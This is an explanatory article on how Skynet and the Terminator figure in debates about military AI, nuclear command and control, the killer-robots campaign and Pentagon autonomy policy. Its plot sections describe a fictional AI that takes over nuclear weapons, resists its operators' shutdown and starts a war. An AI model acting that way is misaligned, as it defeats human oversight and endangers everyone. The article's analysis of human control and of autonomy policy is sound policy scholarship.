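# Skynet and The Terminator in debates about military AI

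## Skynet in the films and nuclear command in reality

Skynet is the fictional computer network at the center of the *Terminator* films, which director James Cameron and producer Gale Anne Hurd began in 1984. In the story, the US military gives Skynet control of the country's strategic weapons, and Skynet uses them to start a nuclear war, then hunts the survivors. Generals, campaigners, scientists, journalists and governments now use the name when they argue about artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, often for opposite ends. Some consider it the standard image for AI in nuclear command. Others complain that it makes a serious worry sound like science fiction. Both views depend on the films' plot, whose details are easy to forget, and on a real chain of command that few people have had reason to learn.

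Britain has flown military communications satellites under the name Skynet since 1969, fifteen years before the first film. The US National Security Agency also used the name for a surveillance program that searched phone records for suspected terrorists.

### The plot

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains the coming war to Sarah Connor, the woman he has traveled back in time to protect. His speech in an April 1983 draft of the script, posted on the website Movie script stuff, is nearly the same as in the finished film. Reese says a new defense computer was "hooked into everything" and "trusted to run it all." It "got smart," came to see all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side," and chose extermination in a microsecond. Under police questioning, he adds that the computer was called Skynet and that a private company built it for SAC-NORAD.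 He means Strategic Air Command, which then ran US bombers and land-based missiles, and the joint US-Canadian command that watches for an attack on North America.

There is little more than that in the first film. Reese was born after the war, and nothing he knows explains why Skynet turned on its own side.

The sequel supplies a cause. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) a reprogrammed Terminator recounts the history in order:

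1. Stealth bombers with computers from a company named Cyberdyne Systems fly without crews and perform perfectly.
2. Congress passes the Skynet Funding Bill.
3. Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, and "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense."
4. It learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29, twenty-five days later.
5. Its operators panic and try to shut it down.
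6. It fires missiles at Russia.

Sarah's son John finds the last step baffling, since the Cold War is over and he thinks of the Russians as friends. The Terminator explains that Skynet expects the Russian counterattack to destroy its enemies at home. Three billion people die in the nuclear war that follows.

In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the Skynet project now sits inside the armed forces and is directed by a lieutenant general, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film. Skynet spreads through the internet under cover of a virus, and the military gives Skynet the job of removing the infection from its networks. By then the software runs on thousands of servers around the world, and the heroes find no central computer to destroy. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet is an operating system that links people's devices. In *Terminator: Dark Fate*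 (2019), it never comes to exist, and Legion, an AI built for cyberwarfare, takes its place. The 1991 version is the useful one for an argument about nuclear command because it is the most explicit about how the machine came to control the missiles.

### A command network and a robot

The films distinguish Skynet from the Terminator, though people often use one name for the other. Reese calls the Terminator an "infiltration unit," a metal combat chassis under living skin. Skynet is "the computer that controlled the Machines," in the words of the 1991 screenplay quoted in Cox's essay *Terminator 2* (1997), and it sends Terminators on missions. Skynet does most of its killing before any Terminators exist, using missiles that the United States already owned.

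An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Terminator fits that definition well, and it makes a kind of mistake that critics of real autonomous weapons worry about. Reese explains in the draft that Skynet's surviving records gave only the target's name and city, so the machine goes after the women named Sarah Connor in Los Angeles one by one and kills two who are not its target.

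Skynet is a command system, so it raises the question of who or what may order the use of weapons, including those that people still fire by hand. A ban on robots that pick their own targets could still allow a computer to control missile silos, while a rule that only a president may order a nuclear launch would not cover drones.

### Where the idea came from

Cameron's treatment for *The Terminator* is dated July 1982, when defense computers that turn on their makers were already familiar in fiction. *Terminator vs. Terminator* (Brians, 1995), an essay on the first two films by a scholar of nuclear war in fiction, traces the premise to *The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film about a supercomputer in charge of the US arsenal. The writer Harlan Ellison thought the film drew on his story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", and Cameron acknowledged some debt under threat of a lawsuit, but Brians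 finds the parallels with *The Forbin Project* much more striking.

Brians also calls Skynet a version of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, and Cox remembered Skynet as a "Reagan-like satellite defense system." The dates fit poorly for the first film. Reagan announced the plan in late March 1983, and the April 1983 script draft already contains Skynet and the "Hunter Killers," whose name Brians derives from SDI's anti-satellite weapons. The link is more plausible for the sequel, whose audience had been hearing about SDI for eight years.

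Cameron, who has since warned about AI himself, wanted the sequel to make people think about nuclear war, and told an interviewer that he would "sugar-coat it with a big epic action thriller." Brians doubted that this worked. His main objection is that both films give nuclear weapons a mind of their own, which excuses the politicians who keep the weapons and the voters who elect them. That seems fair to Reese's speech in the 1984 film, but less fair to the 1991 account, where Congress approves the money and somebody agrees to take human decisions out of the system before the machine has done anything wrong.

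### How a nuclear order travels

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends its orders. The American version is a collection of separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, rather than a single machine. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of 250 systems. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how the military services added them piece by piece from the 1950s on, often with little thought for how they would fit together.

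If another country launches a missile at the United States, satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes of liftoff. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missile, so officers can check the satellite data against a second kind of evidence. If the warning suggests an attack or another unusual event, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and other advisers (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

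The president alone then decides whether to launch. Advisers may counsel against a launch, but they must pass on and carry out the order once the president gives it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear forces, described his role as giving advice.

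From there the order goes out as an Emergency Action Message. STRATCOM's operations center in Omaha, Nebraska, can send these messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines. If an attack destroys the centers on the ground, flying command posts can take over. Finally, a crew receives the order and launches the weapon.

NC3 must meet two conflicting demands. It must always let the president's order through, whatever the conditions, and never allow a launch by accident or without the president's authority. Cortino and Murphy call this the "always/never" requirement. Much of the pressure for automation comes from the "always" demand, because time is short. An intercontinental missile leaves up to half an hour for the entire sequence, and Klare (2020) points out in *'Skynet' Revisited* that some newer missiles, fired from closer range, could arrive in five minutes.

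### Where software already takes part

Computers were part of this chain long before the films. In the late 1950s, a system called SAGE used one of the first computer networks to link the centers that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles against Soviet bombers.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that modern warning systems use software with fixed rules to recognize a launch and work out the missile's path, and that human operators then check the result. Planners have generally preferred such software because the same input always yields the same output, which lets engineers verify it in advance. Newer tools play supporting roles. NORAD's Pathfinder program merges data from more than 300 sensors that once fed separate systems, so that operators see one picture. Other programs predict equipment failures or help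 analysts find mobile missile launchers in satellite images.

All of this is narrow AI, which does a limited set of tasks. Skynet is general AI, which can do most tasks a person can, and its abilities go well beyond that.

Decision-support software is closer to the president's decision. It gathers, sorts or interprets information, or suggests options, for a person who decides. It ranges from programs that remove duplicate radar tracks to programs that estimate an enemy's intentions and offer a commander a menu of responses. Klare judged the second kind to be in its infancy in 2020. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review did not mention AI by name, but by 2025 STRATCOM said it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making," as Mishra and Reiner record.

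STRATCOM paired that with a promise to keep a human in the loop. The phrase means that a machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it, so it matters which actions require approval. The same system can require a president's approval for a launch but let a program discard a sensor reading as noise without anyone's approval. Cortino and Murphy also give the phrase a moral sense, in which the human is the responsible decision-maker on lethal force. They report that the US government, in a 2024 submission to the United Nations, objected to the phrase as misleading because many weapons already in common use need very little from their operators.

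### The film's steps beside the real ones

Delegated launch authority is permission for someone or something other than the president to order the use of nuclear weapons. The table compares the Terminator's account of 1991 with present US practice and marks where a real Skynet would need such permission.

| Step in *Terminator 2* | Nearest real counterpart | Needs delegated launch authority? |
|---|---|---|
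| Bombers fly without crews and perform perfectly | Militaries use drones widely, but crews fly US nuclear bombers | No |
| Congress funds the network | Congress funds NC3 modernization; the Pentagon asked for $7 billion for fiscal year 2021 | No |
| Human decisions leave strategic defense | None; the president alone can order a launch | Yes, this step is the delegation |
| The network learns and becomes self-aware | Narrow AI for warning, maintenance and analysis | No |
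| Operators try to shut it down | Operators can take software out of service, but NC3 as a whole must keep working under attack | No |
| The network attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike | The president orders, STRATCOM transmits, crews launch | Yes, or the means to forge a valid order |

Only the removal of human decisions and the attack require the machine to hold launch authority, and the attack depends on that removal. Self-awareness gets most of the attention in popular versions of the story but matters less than it seems to. A program without self-awareness could launch missiles through an ordinary fault if it had authority over the silos, while a self-aware program confined to sorting radar tracks could not fire anything. The "never" half of the always/never requirement is meant to prevent launches caused by ordinary faults or forged orders.

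As in the shutdown scene, operators would struggle to turn off a machine that had taken over all of NC3. Engineers give NC3 spare links and airborne command posts so that no enemy can disable it with one strike, and these would make the machine about as hard for its operators to shut down as for an attacker. Skynet's plan works because it can count on Russia to retaliate, which is outside American control. The Soviet Union did build a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to ensure retaliation.

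Sources disagree about how reassuring the table is. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an article in AI Frontiers, quotes a study's finding that nuclear command has for decades "synthesized automation but not autonomy," and argues that militaries are buying AI for other purposes. Klare agrees that no Pentagon plan resembles Skynet, but he worries about the steps before the decision. If software assesses what the enemy is doing and narrows down the possible responses, a president could keep full authority and still rely on the software's assessment and choose from its list of options.

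The two positions are closer than they look, since neither writer expects a computer to receive the launch order. They disagree about whether a computer that gives advice has a part in the decision. Klare makes a good case that it can, because people under stress tend to trust a computer's output over their own judgment, a habit researchers call automation bias.

His counterexample dates from September 1983, five months after the script draft in which Reese describes Skynet. A Soviet watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a computer warning of an American missile attack. He held off, then told his superiors he believed the warning was an error, which it was. The computer had no authority to launch anything, so the danger was that the officer would believe it.

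## How the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots handled the film image, 2012–2014

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organizations (NGOs) that has worked since 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It is concerned with machines like the Terminator rather than command networks like Skynet. Reporters were bound to illustrate the subject with the film, so the founders had to decide early whether to fight the comparison or use it.

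Most of the evidence about what the campaigners decided comes from Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. She interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She knew the campaign well but was not neutral, having written blog posts defending it against its critics.

### From refusal to launch

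Carpenter writes in *The SkyNet factor* (2014), on the site Good Authority, that reporters were describing military robots with images from *The Terminator* and the television series *Battlestar Galactica* as early as 2007. In 2008 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, gave reporters a legal reason to worry. The laws of war require an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and he could see no way for an autonomous robot to do it. By 2009 he and a few other scientists and philosophers were raising the alarm through a new body, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose mission statement does not mention science fiction.

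Established disarmament groups declined when the committee asked them for help. According to Carpenter, they feared that people would mistake the issue for science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood fears. This is the clearest sign that the film image did harm, since for several years it apparently kept the people best able to lobby on the issue from taking it up.

In March 2012, Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, became the first NGO to call for a ban. In its statement, the group conceded that "some may dismiss" autonomous military robots as science fiction, but argued that they were getting closer to reality.

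Representatives of seven NGOs founded the campaign at a meeting in New York on October 19, 2012. A month later, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. The report argued that fully autonomous weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the deaths. In its announcement, Human Rights Watch (2012) said these future weapons were "sometimes called 'killer robots.'" The news agency AFP's story that day, *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (Smith, 2012), opened with "Hollywood-style robots able to shoot people."

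### What the coalition asked for

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London on April 22 and 23, 2013, with a conference of some 60 activists, a press conference and a briefing in Parliament. Its *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) called for a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using these weapons, through a treaty and national laws. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the coalition, had helped to win a precedent in 1995, a pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers.

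The campaign gave several reasons:

- A robot could not make the judgments the law requires, such as whether a person is a civilian or whether an attack would do disproportionate harm.
- If it killed the wrong people, it would be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer was responsible.
- Once one country deployed such weapons, others might feel they had to follow.
- Leaders who expected fewer casualties among their own troops might go to war more readily.

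None of this depends on a machine turning against its makers, and a perfectly obedient weapon would raise all four problems.

The argument was about where existing technology was heading. The campaign said the United States, China, Israel, Russia and Britain were moving toward full combat autonomy. Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London* records a British Ministry of Defence spokesperson's reply that there were no plans to replace skilled personnel with fully autonomous systems. The spokesperson acknowledged that the navy's Phalanx guns, which defend ships against missiles, could run in an automatic mode, but said a human operator oversaw the whole engagement.

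Governments took up the subject quickly. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria. That November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May. The CCW is a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The meeting came only thirteen months after the campaign's launch, so the film image had not kept diplomats away.

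### The name and the disclaimer

The campaign rejected the Terminator comparison on its first day. Its launch statement quoted Sharkey as saying that killer robots were "not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots" but computer-directed weapons that could find and attack targets after launch without further human involvement. The distinction doesn't quite fit the film, since the Terminator of 1984 also follows orders. Sharkey was ruling out a rebellion by machines, which in the films is carried out by Skynet.

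Despite the disclaimer, AFP's *Rights group launches campaign to ban 'killer robots'* (2013), sent out the same day, described a campaign against "Terminator-style 'killer robots.'"

Although the campaign disowned the film, it adopted a name that brings the film to mind. Campaigners told Carpenter that they used "killer robots" with the press and public because ordinary people would understand it. She also saw the name as a way to deal with ridicule they would face anyway. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, compared this approach to advice from a character in *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." He thought campaigners did best to mention science fiction early and then move on to the real world.

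The rest of the branding distanced the campaign from the film. At the launch, the campaign had a friendly talking robot called David Wreckham hand out bumper stickers in Parliament Square. The logo showed gears and crosshairs, with no glowing red eyes. Carpenter reports that campaigners chose these images to weaken the link with Hollywood in people's minds. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the campaign's coordinator, said they kept repeating that "we're not talking about the Terminator" and used humor to show that they did not oppose robots in general: "we love robots. Just don't weaponize them."

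Campaigners used different terms with diplomats and military lawyers, speaking of "fully autonomous weapons" and the legal principles of distinction and proportionality. They also asked for "meaningful human control," which requires a person to have real command over each decision to attack, and not just a formal role in the process.

Carpenter says the campaign "generally" avoided science fiction metaphors apart from its name. The bibliography of her 2016 article lists two exceptions, both written by Wareham in early 2014. "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" appeared on the campaign's website, and Human Rights Watch posted "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" a week before the Geneva meeting. Carpenter points out that news editors usually write the headlines on opinion articles, but that would not explain a title on the campaign's own site. The campaigners seem to have kept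 films out of their legal case but used them for publicity when one came out.

### Geneva, May 2014

Delegates from 87 countries spoke at the experts' meeting, and seventeen lawyers, roboticists and ethicists presented differing views. Journalists again drew on films in their coverage. *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" with a still from *Robocop*. Reuters used a similar headline and a picture from *The Terminator*.

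Carpenter heard no campaigner in the room use either film to argue their case. She writes that the speakers who brought up science fiction were proponents of autonomous weapons who wanted to dismiss the coalition's case as hype. She gives the example of Nils Melzer of the Geneva Center for Security Policy, who began his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view rather than "demonizing" the weapons. Carpenter took this as a veiled jab at the NGOs. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favors developing such weapons, accused the coalition of relying on "pathos" and "hype," though neither word refers to a film.

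This account comes from one observer and gives only one specific example of a speaker using the film, Melzer's slide. But it reverses the usual assumption about who benefits from the comparison. A delegate who associates autonomous weapons with the Terminator may conclude that the danger is imaginary, which helps opponents of a treaty.

Skynet itself is hardly mentioned in any of this. The name appears only in the headline of Carpenter's article on the meeting, and the text is about Terminators, Robocop and the robots of *Battlestar Galactica*.

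### The case against the name

Critics thought the campaign was benefiting from the fears it disowned. Before the launch, Gregory McNeal accused Human Rights Watch in *Forbes* of "scare tactics" that simplified complex legal, moral and technological questions. Carpenter quotes the passage on the blog Duck of Minerva. McNeal considered the "killer robots" meme central to both the publicity and the expert analysis. Keith Wagstaff of NBC News asked whether hysteria about a "robopocalypse" might hold back technology that could save lives. Joshua Foust argued that American science fiction had taught people that machines acting without human input would be humanity's downfall, and that some objections to autonomous weapons came from that lesson.

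Carpenter first replied to Foust, also on Duck of Minerva, that Hollywood has many lethal robots that audiences like. She named R2-D2, Data from *Star Trek* and the reprogrammed Terminator who protects John Connor in the second film. One unpersuaded reader pointed out that several of these robots seem good mainly because they fight bad robots, which does little to make killer robots in general look safe.

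The campaigners' better reply was that their objections came from the laws of war and would stand even if nobody had made the films. This answers Foust's argument about where the concern came from. It doesn't settle Wagstaff's question of whether autonomous weapons might spare civilians, which depends on how the weapons perform, whatever they are called. McNeal's charge that the name was a scare tactic was easier to test. If it was true, people should be more hostile to "killer robots" than to "autonomous weapons."

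### Whether the film moves opinion

For *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov in May of that year. She found that 55 percent opposed completely autonomous weapons in war and 26 percent favored them, while 53 percent backed the campaign for a ban. Half the sample read about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots," and a second question likewise compared "fully autonomous weapons" with "killer robots," but the wording made almost no difference. Half the respondents also said which films they had seen, including *The Terminator*, before giving their views on the weapons, and half did so afterward. Neither having seen the film nor being reminded of it had a significant effect. However, a later analysis by Carpenter and Young in *International Studies Quarterly* (2018), apparently of the same survey, found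 that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, and that a reminder strengthened their opposition. More recent evidence from India seems to suggest that stories do influence opinion. In a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan asked 510 people there which of four popular stories about AI in war had most influenced their thinking, and only 5 percent answered "none of them."

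The two results conflict less than they appear to. The American experiment tested whether reminding people of *The Terminator* changed their answers. Americans had known the film for almost thirty years, so the experiment could not show what they would think if the films did not exist. With about 500 people in each group, it could also have missed a difference of a few points. The Indian respondents were judging what had influenced them, which people do badly, and the question invited them to pick a story. The most common choice, at 35 percent, was the story in which smarter weapons protect their makers and attack on their behalf. The frightening story, a machine uprising, came second at 25 percent.

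There is fairly good evidence that the name "killer robots" did not create the American public's opposition, but weaker evidence on whether decades of films helped to form it. The disarmament groups had feared at the start that people would view the issue as science fiction. If the name had made the weapons seem less serious, opposition should have fallen in the wording test, but it barely changed.

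Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, agreed with Carpenter that the public opposed autonomous weapons in principle, but wrote on Duck of Minerva (2016) that support rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. A government's claim that it needs the weapons may therefore be a bigger problem for campaigners than a newspaper's picture of a robot skull.

### The campaign and its image since then

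Campaigners were still distancing themselves from the film in 2019. "We are not talking about Terminator," the AI researcher Toby Walsh told a scientific meeting that February, as Intagliata reported in *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?* He meant much simpler technologies, at most a few years away. By then supporters of a ban had given the public a different image, the small drones of the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*. The campaign had also commissioned a poll in 26 countries, in which 61 percent opposed autonomous weapons and 22 percent supported them, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). Opposition had been 56 percent two years earlier.

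The campaign's demand has changed more than its branding. At the same 2019 meeting, Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the scientists' committee, said campaigners were seeking a general requirement of meaningful human control rather than a complete ban on a specific technical capability. By March 2025 the coalition had shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots, keeping "killer robots," the two words its critics disliked most, and was calling for "new international law on autonomy in weapons systems."

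"Killer robots" remains a familiar label in 2026, but it covers only part of public opinion on military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries that January about six military uses, from reading satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country accepted the last use least, which helps the campaign. Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions lowered support for that use but had little effect on overall support for the six uses.

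The survey asked about fears that resemble film plots, such as losing control to AI and AI threatening humanity's existence, but not about films themselves. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who rated AI's risks higher were more supportive of military AI. The researchers suggest that some respondents may think their own side needs the technology because it is dangerous.

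## The Pentagon's "Terminator conundrum" and its "Iron Man" answer, 2016–2018

In Geneva in 2014, Nils Melzer showed a Terminator on his slides, apparently to make the campaigners' fears look overblown. In January 2016, General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-highest officer in the US military, used the same film to name a problem he took seriously, the "terminator conundrum." That May, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, told an audience that people who heard his plans thought of Skynet, while he thought of Iron Man. Both men were explaining their own program, since they helped chair the panel that oversaw it.

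### The Third Offset

The program was the Third Offset Strategy. In Pentagon usage, an offset makes up for an opponent's advantage with better technology and new ways of fighting. The first, in the 1950s, put small nuclear weapons on the battlefield to counter larger Soviet armies in Europe. The second, begun in the 1970s, relied on precision-guided weapons and stealth. By 2015 Work believed Russia and China were close to matching the United States in guided weapons, and he hoped to regain the lead with AI.

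In a speech that December, published as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), he listed five parts:

- Learning software would sort intelligence and respond to attacks that come too fast for people, such as cyberattacks.
- Computers would help people make decisions, as the F-35 pilot's helmet does by merging data into one display.
- Soldiers would get wearable electronics and perhaps powered exoskeletons.
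- Crewed and uncrewed machines would fight together, like the Apache helicopter and the Gray Eagle drone.
- Weapons linked to a network would keep working under jamming and cyberattack. Work called them "semi-autonomous" when he described them and "autonomous" when he summed up.

All five would depend on what Work called a learning network. For example, a ship might fire seven missiles at an enemy fleet, with one climbing to watch how the fleet defends itself. That missile reports anything unfamiliar, software works out a response, and a commander changes the programming of the next seven missiles. The news site Military.com called the idea a "thinking battle command network" in *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016). The network is closer in form to Skynet than to a Terminator, although his version includes a human commander.

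The sums were modest by Pentagon standards. In Eliason's *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (2017), Work put them at about $25 billion over fiscal years 2016 to 2018, out of a budget of some $600 billion a year.

### What Selva meant

Selva coined his phrase at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, after the moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, asked about uncrewed vehicles. The Brookings transcript, *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), records him replying that the military could already build autonomous vehicles for air, land and sea. The hard question, he said, was whether to let them attack. If such a machine had an intelligence of its own, he asked, how would anyone "know with certainty what it's going to do"?

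O'Hanlon pointed out that a sea mine already detonates by itself when it detects the right sound. Selva called such weapons "robotic, but not intelligent." Engineers write the rules these weapons follow and test them until they know what the weapons will do, whereas a weapon that learns develops some of its own rules. Selva was willing to let a weapon learn what a target looks like and identify one, but a person had to decide whether to attack it.

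When an audience member asked about testing, Selva explained that the Pentagon tests machines until they break, which does not work for software that has learned its behavior. Still a pilot, he compared the problem with his yearly flight check, in which an examiner asks him 101 questions about the airplane and then tries to trick him into breaking a rule he has just recited. As far as he knew, nobody had built software that could report what it had learned to an examiner, and he wanted that ability before the military placed high confidence in such weapons.

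The conundrum was therefore about verification, and Selva was not predicting a rebellion. Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* introduced the Skynet comparison, inviting readers to "think Skynet" and running a still of the robot army from the third film. Selva had discussed nuclear command earlier that morning without mentioning any film. He observed in passing that command networks would have to react to attackers by themselves and would need AI to do it. That remark was much closer to Skynet's role in the story than anything he said about Terminators, but no one followed up on it.

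In August 2016 Selva returned to the theme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The Pentagon's news service suggested in its report (Garamone, 2016) that the idea behind the films might not be "so far-fetched." Selva said that US forces would not build tools that "absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence on the enemy," and called this "a fairly bright line." He also admitted that a crude robot able to make that decision already existed, and that the Pentagon's work could bring it "dangerously close to that line." The "dangerously close" remark appears in *Ground Robotics*, a set of slides by Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

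Selva expected some countries to break any agreement on such weapons, but still thought an agreement worth having. Military.com's *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* reported his argument that without agreed limits, nobody would have a baseline for judging whether a country was on its way to "creating something like a Terminator." Selva, a Pentagon official, was making an arms controller's argument, and he used the image that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had disowned.

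### Why Work preferred Iron Man

Work made his comparison at the Atlantic Council on May 2, 2016, in a keynote on the Third Offset and how artists could help with it. In the Marvel films, the inventor Tony Stark wears powered armor with an AI, JARVIS, that helps him fly and fight. Breaking Defense's *Iron Man, Not Terminator* quotes Work describing the ideal as a machine that assists while "the human is still in control in all matters." At an Air Force conference that September, he repeated the assurance that the Pentagon wasn't seeking Skynet, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

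The Iron Man comparison fits the F-35 helmet well. It fits the learning network less well, because Stark is inside the machine and can see what it is doing, while a commander directing a swarm of drones relies mostly on information from the software. The films are also less reassuring than Work suggested. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, released a year before his talk, Stark builds an AI to defend the planet, and it decides to wipe out humanity.

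Work made a better point with *Star Trek*. He doubted that the best commander would be one who always listened to the machine, and he wanted the military to train young officers to trust their own judgment, as Captain Kirk does. Such training would at least partly address the automation bias that worried Klare.

Work made exceptions to "in all matters." In the 2017 interview with Eliason, he said the Pentagon might delegate decisions to machines in cyber defense, electronic warfare and probably missile defense, where people react too slowly. He had earlier cited Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where incoming rockets will land and does not intercept those that will hit empty ground. He said humans would always decide on offensive attacks, but that people would need to look at the question again in 30 years.

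### The directive behind the assurance

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Pentagon's written policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* the same month. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

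The directive does not require a human in the loop. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, opens by assigning responsibilities for "developing and using" autonomous functions, so it does not ban them. The campaigners' standard of "meaningful human control" is much stricter, since it covers each decision to attack.

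Few people seem to have read the policy closely. When Selva testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on July 18, 2017, Senator Gary Peters told him that, under the policy, no machine could take lethal action without a human operator "in the decision-making loop." The text was less strict than that, but Selva did not correct him. Selva gave his own position, saying he was "an advocate for keeping that restriction" because the laws of war require proportionate and discriminate attacks. He also warned against unleashing "a set of robots that we do not know how to control."

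He also predicted "a raucous debate" inside the Pentagon about whether to take humans out of the decision. Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva Says US Must Not Let Robots Decide Who Dies* (2017) reported that he found Frank Kendall's opposing argument "very compelling." Kendall, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, had argued that human control could leave US forces too slow. In the transcript, Selva uses "very compelling" to describe the speed and accuracy that AI could bring to command, and he does not mention Kendall in that answer.

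The 2023 revision expanded the document from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that it added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to manage reviews, but no major new limits, and called the result more like R2-D2 than a Terminator.

A larger change may be coming. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed rewrite, asking what would protect troops and allies if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the directive's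 definitions. The deadline passed on September 3, apparently without a published replacement.

### Restraint at home, Terminators abroad

Work's assurance covered only his own side. In the same month that he praised Iron Man at an Atlantic Council event, and perhaps at the same event, he asked what would happen "if our competitors go to Terminators" and those machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad." Scharre's slides quote the remark beside Kendall's "Others are going to do it."

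In his 2015 speech, Work hypothesized that authoritarian governments see people as the weak link and will drift toward full automation. He told another audience that fully automated weapons might also appeal to these governments by keeping power in a few leaders' hands, the NZ Herald reported. As evidence, he cited Soviet plans for an automated strike network and a forecast by Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, that fully robotic units would soon be possible.

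That is weak evidence for a rule about types of government, and existing weapons don't fit the rule well. The clearest example of an autonomous weapon at the time was the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles an area, searches for enemy radars and attacks them without further permission. Scharre (2017), in *Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs Comments on Autonomous Weapons*, listed its buyers as Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Israel, Chile, India and South Korea are democracies. The United States had also developed two experimental weapons of this kind, which his slides list as canceled.

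The same fear led officials and senators to different policies. Selva used it to argue for international rules and for studying such weapons to find their weaknesses. Peters praised American restraint, then asked about Russian plans for weapons that use neural networks to choose targets. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Third Offset was not "moving very fast," and Selva proposed faster prototyping and quicker adoption of software for tasks such as recognizing targets.

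The argument for a build-up has an advantage because it is very hard to disprove. Foreign inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell whether a drone's software waits for permission to fire. Robert Work conceded in 2017 that the United States would not see many of its rivals' advances "until we fight them." If so, a lack of evidence that China has Terminators reassures nobody in Washington, and Beijing is unlikely to trust an American promise not to have them.

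Work had set out the plan, the reasons and the first spending before either man made his comparison, so the films' imagery mainly helped to explain decisions already under way. It also drew attention away from the choices officers faced. Scharre told his audience that the issue was "not about whether or not we build 'Terminators'" and asked instead what a drone should be free to attack once it has lost its radio link.

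Since then, the build-up has outpaced the rules. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told the military to speed up its adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### What is left of "narrow AI"

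Work gave his fullest answer to the Skynet comparison in October 2018, after leaving office. "We are not talking about Skynets and we're not talking about Terminators," he told a technology conference. Those would need general AI, he said, which "sets its own goals and can change them." The Pentagon wanted narrow systems that could draw up courses of action for a given task and choose among them. Defense One's *Pentagon Doesn't Want Real Artificial Intelligence In War, Former Official Says* (2018) records his example of a missile that spots a tank formation, identifies the command tank and picks the deadliest way to hit it. He called this "a totally autonomous weapon" and "a good thing."

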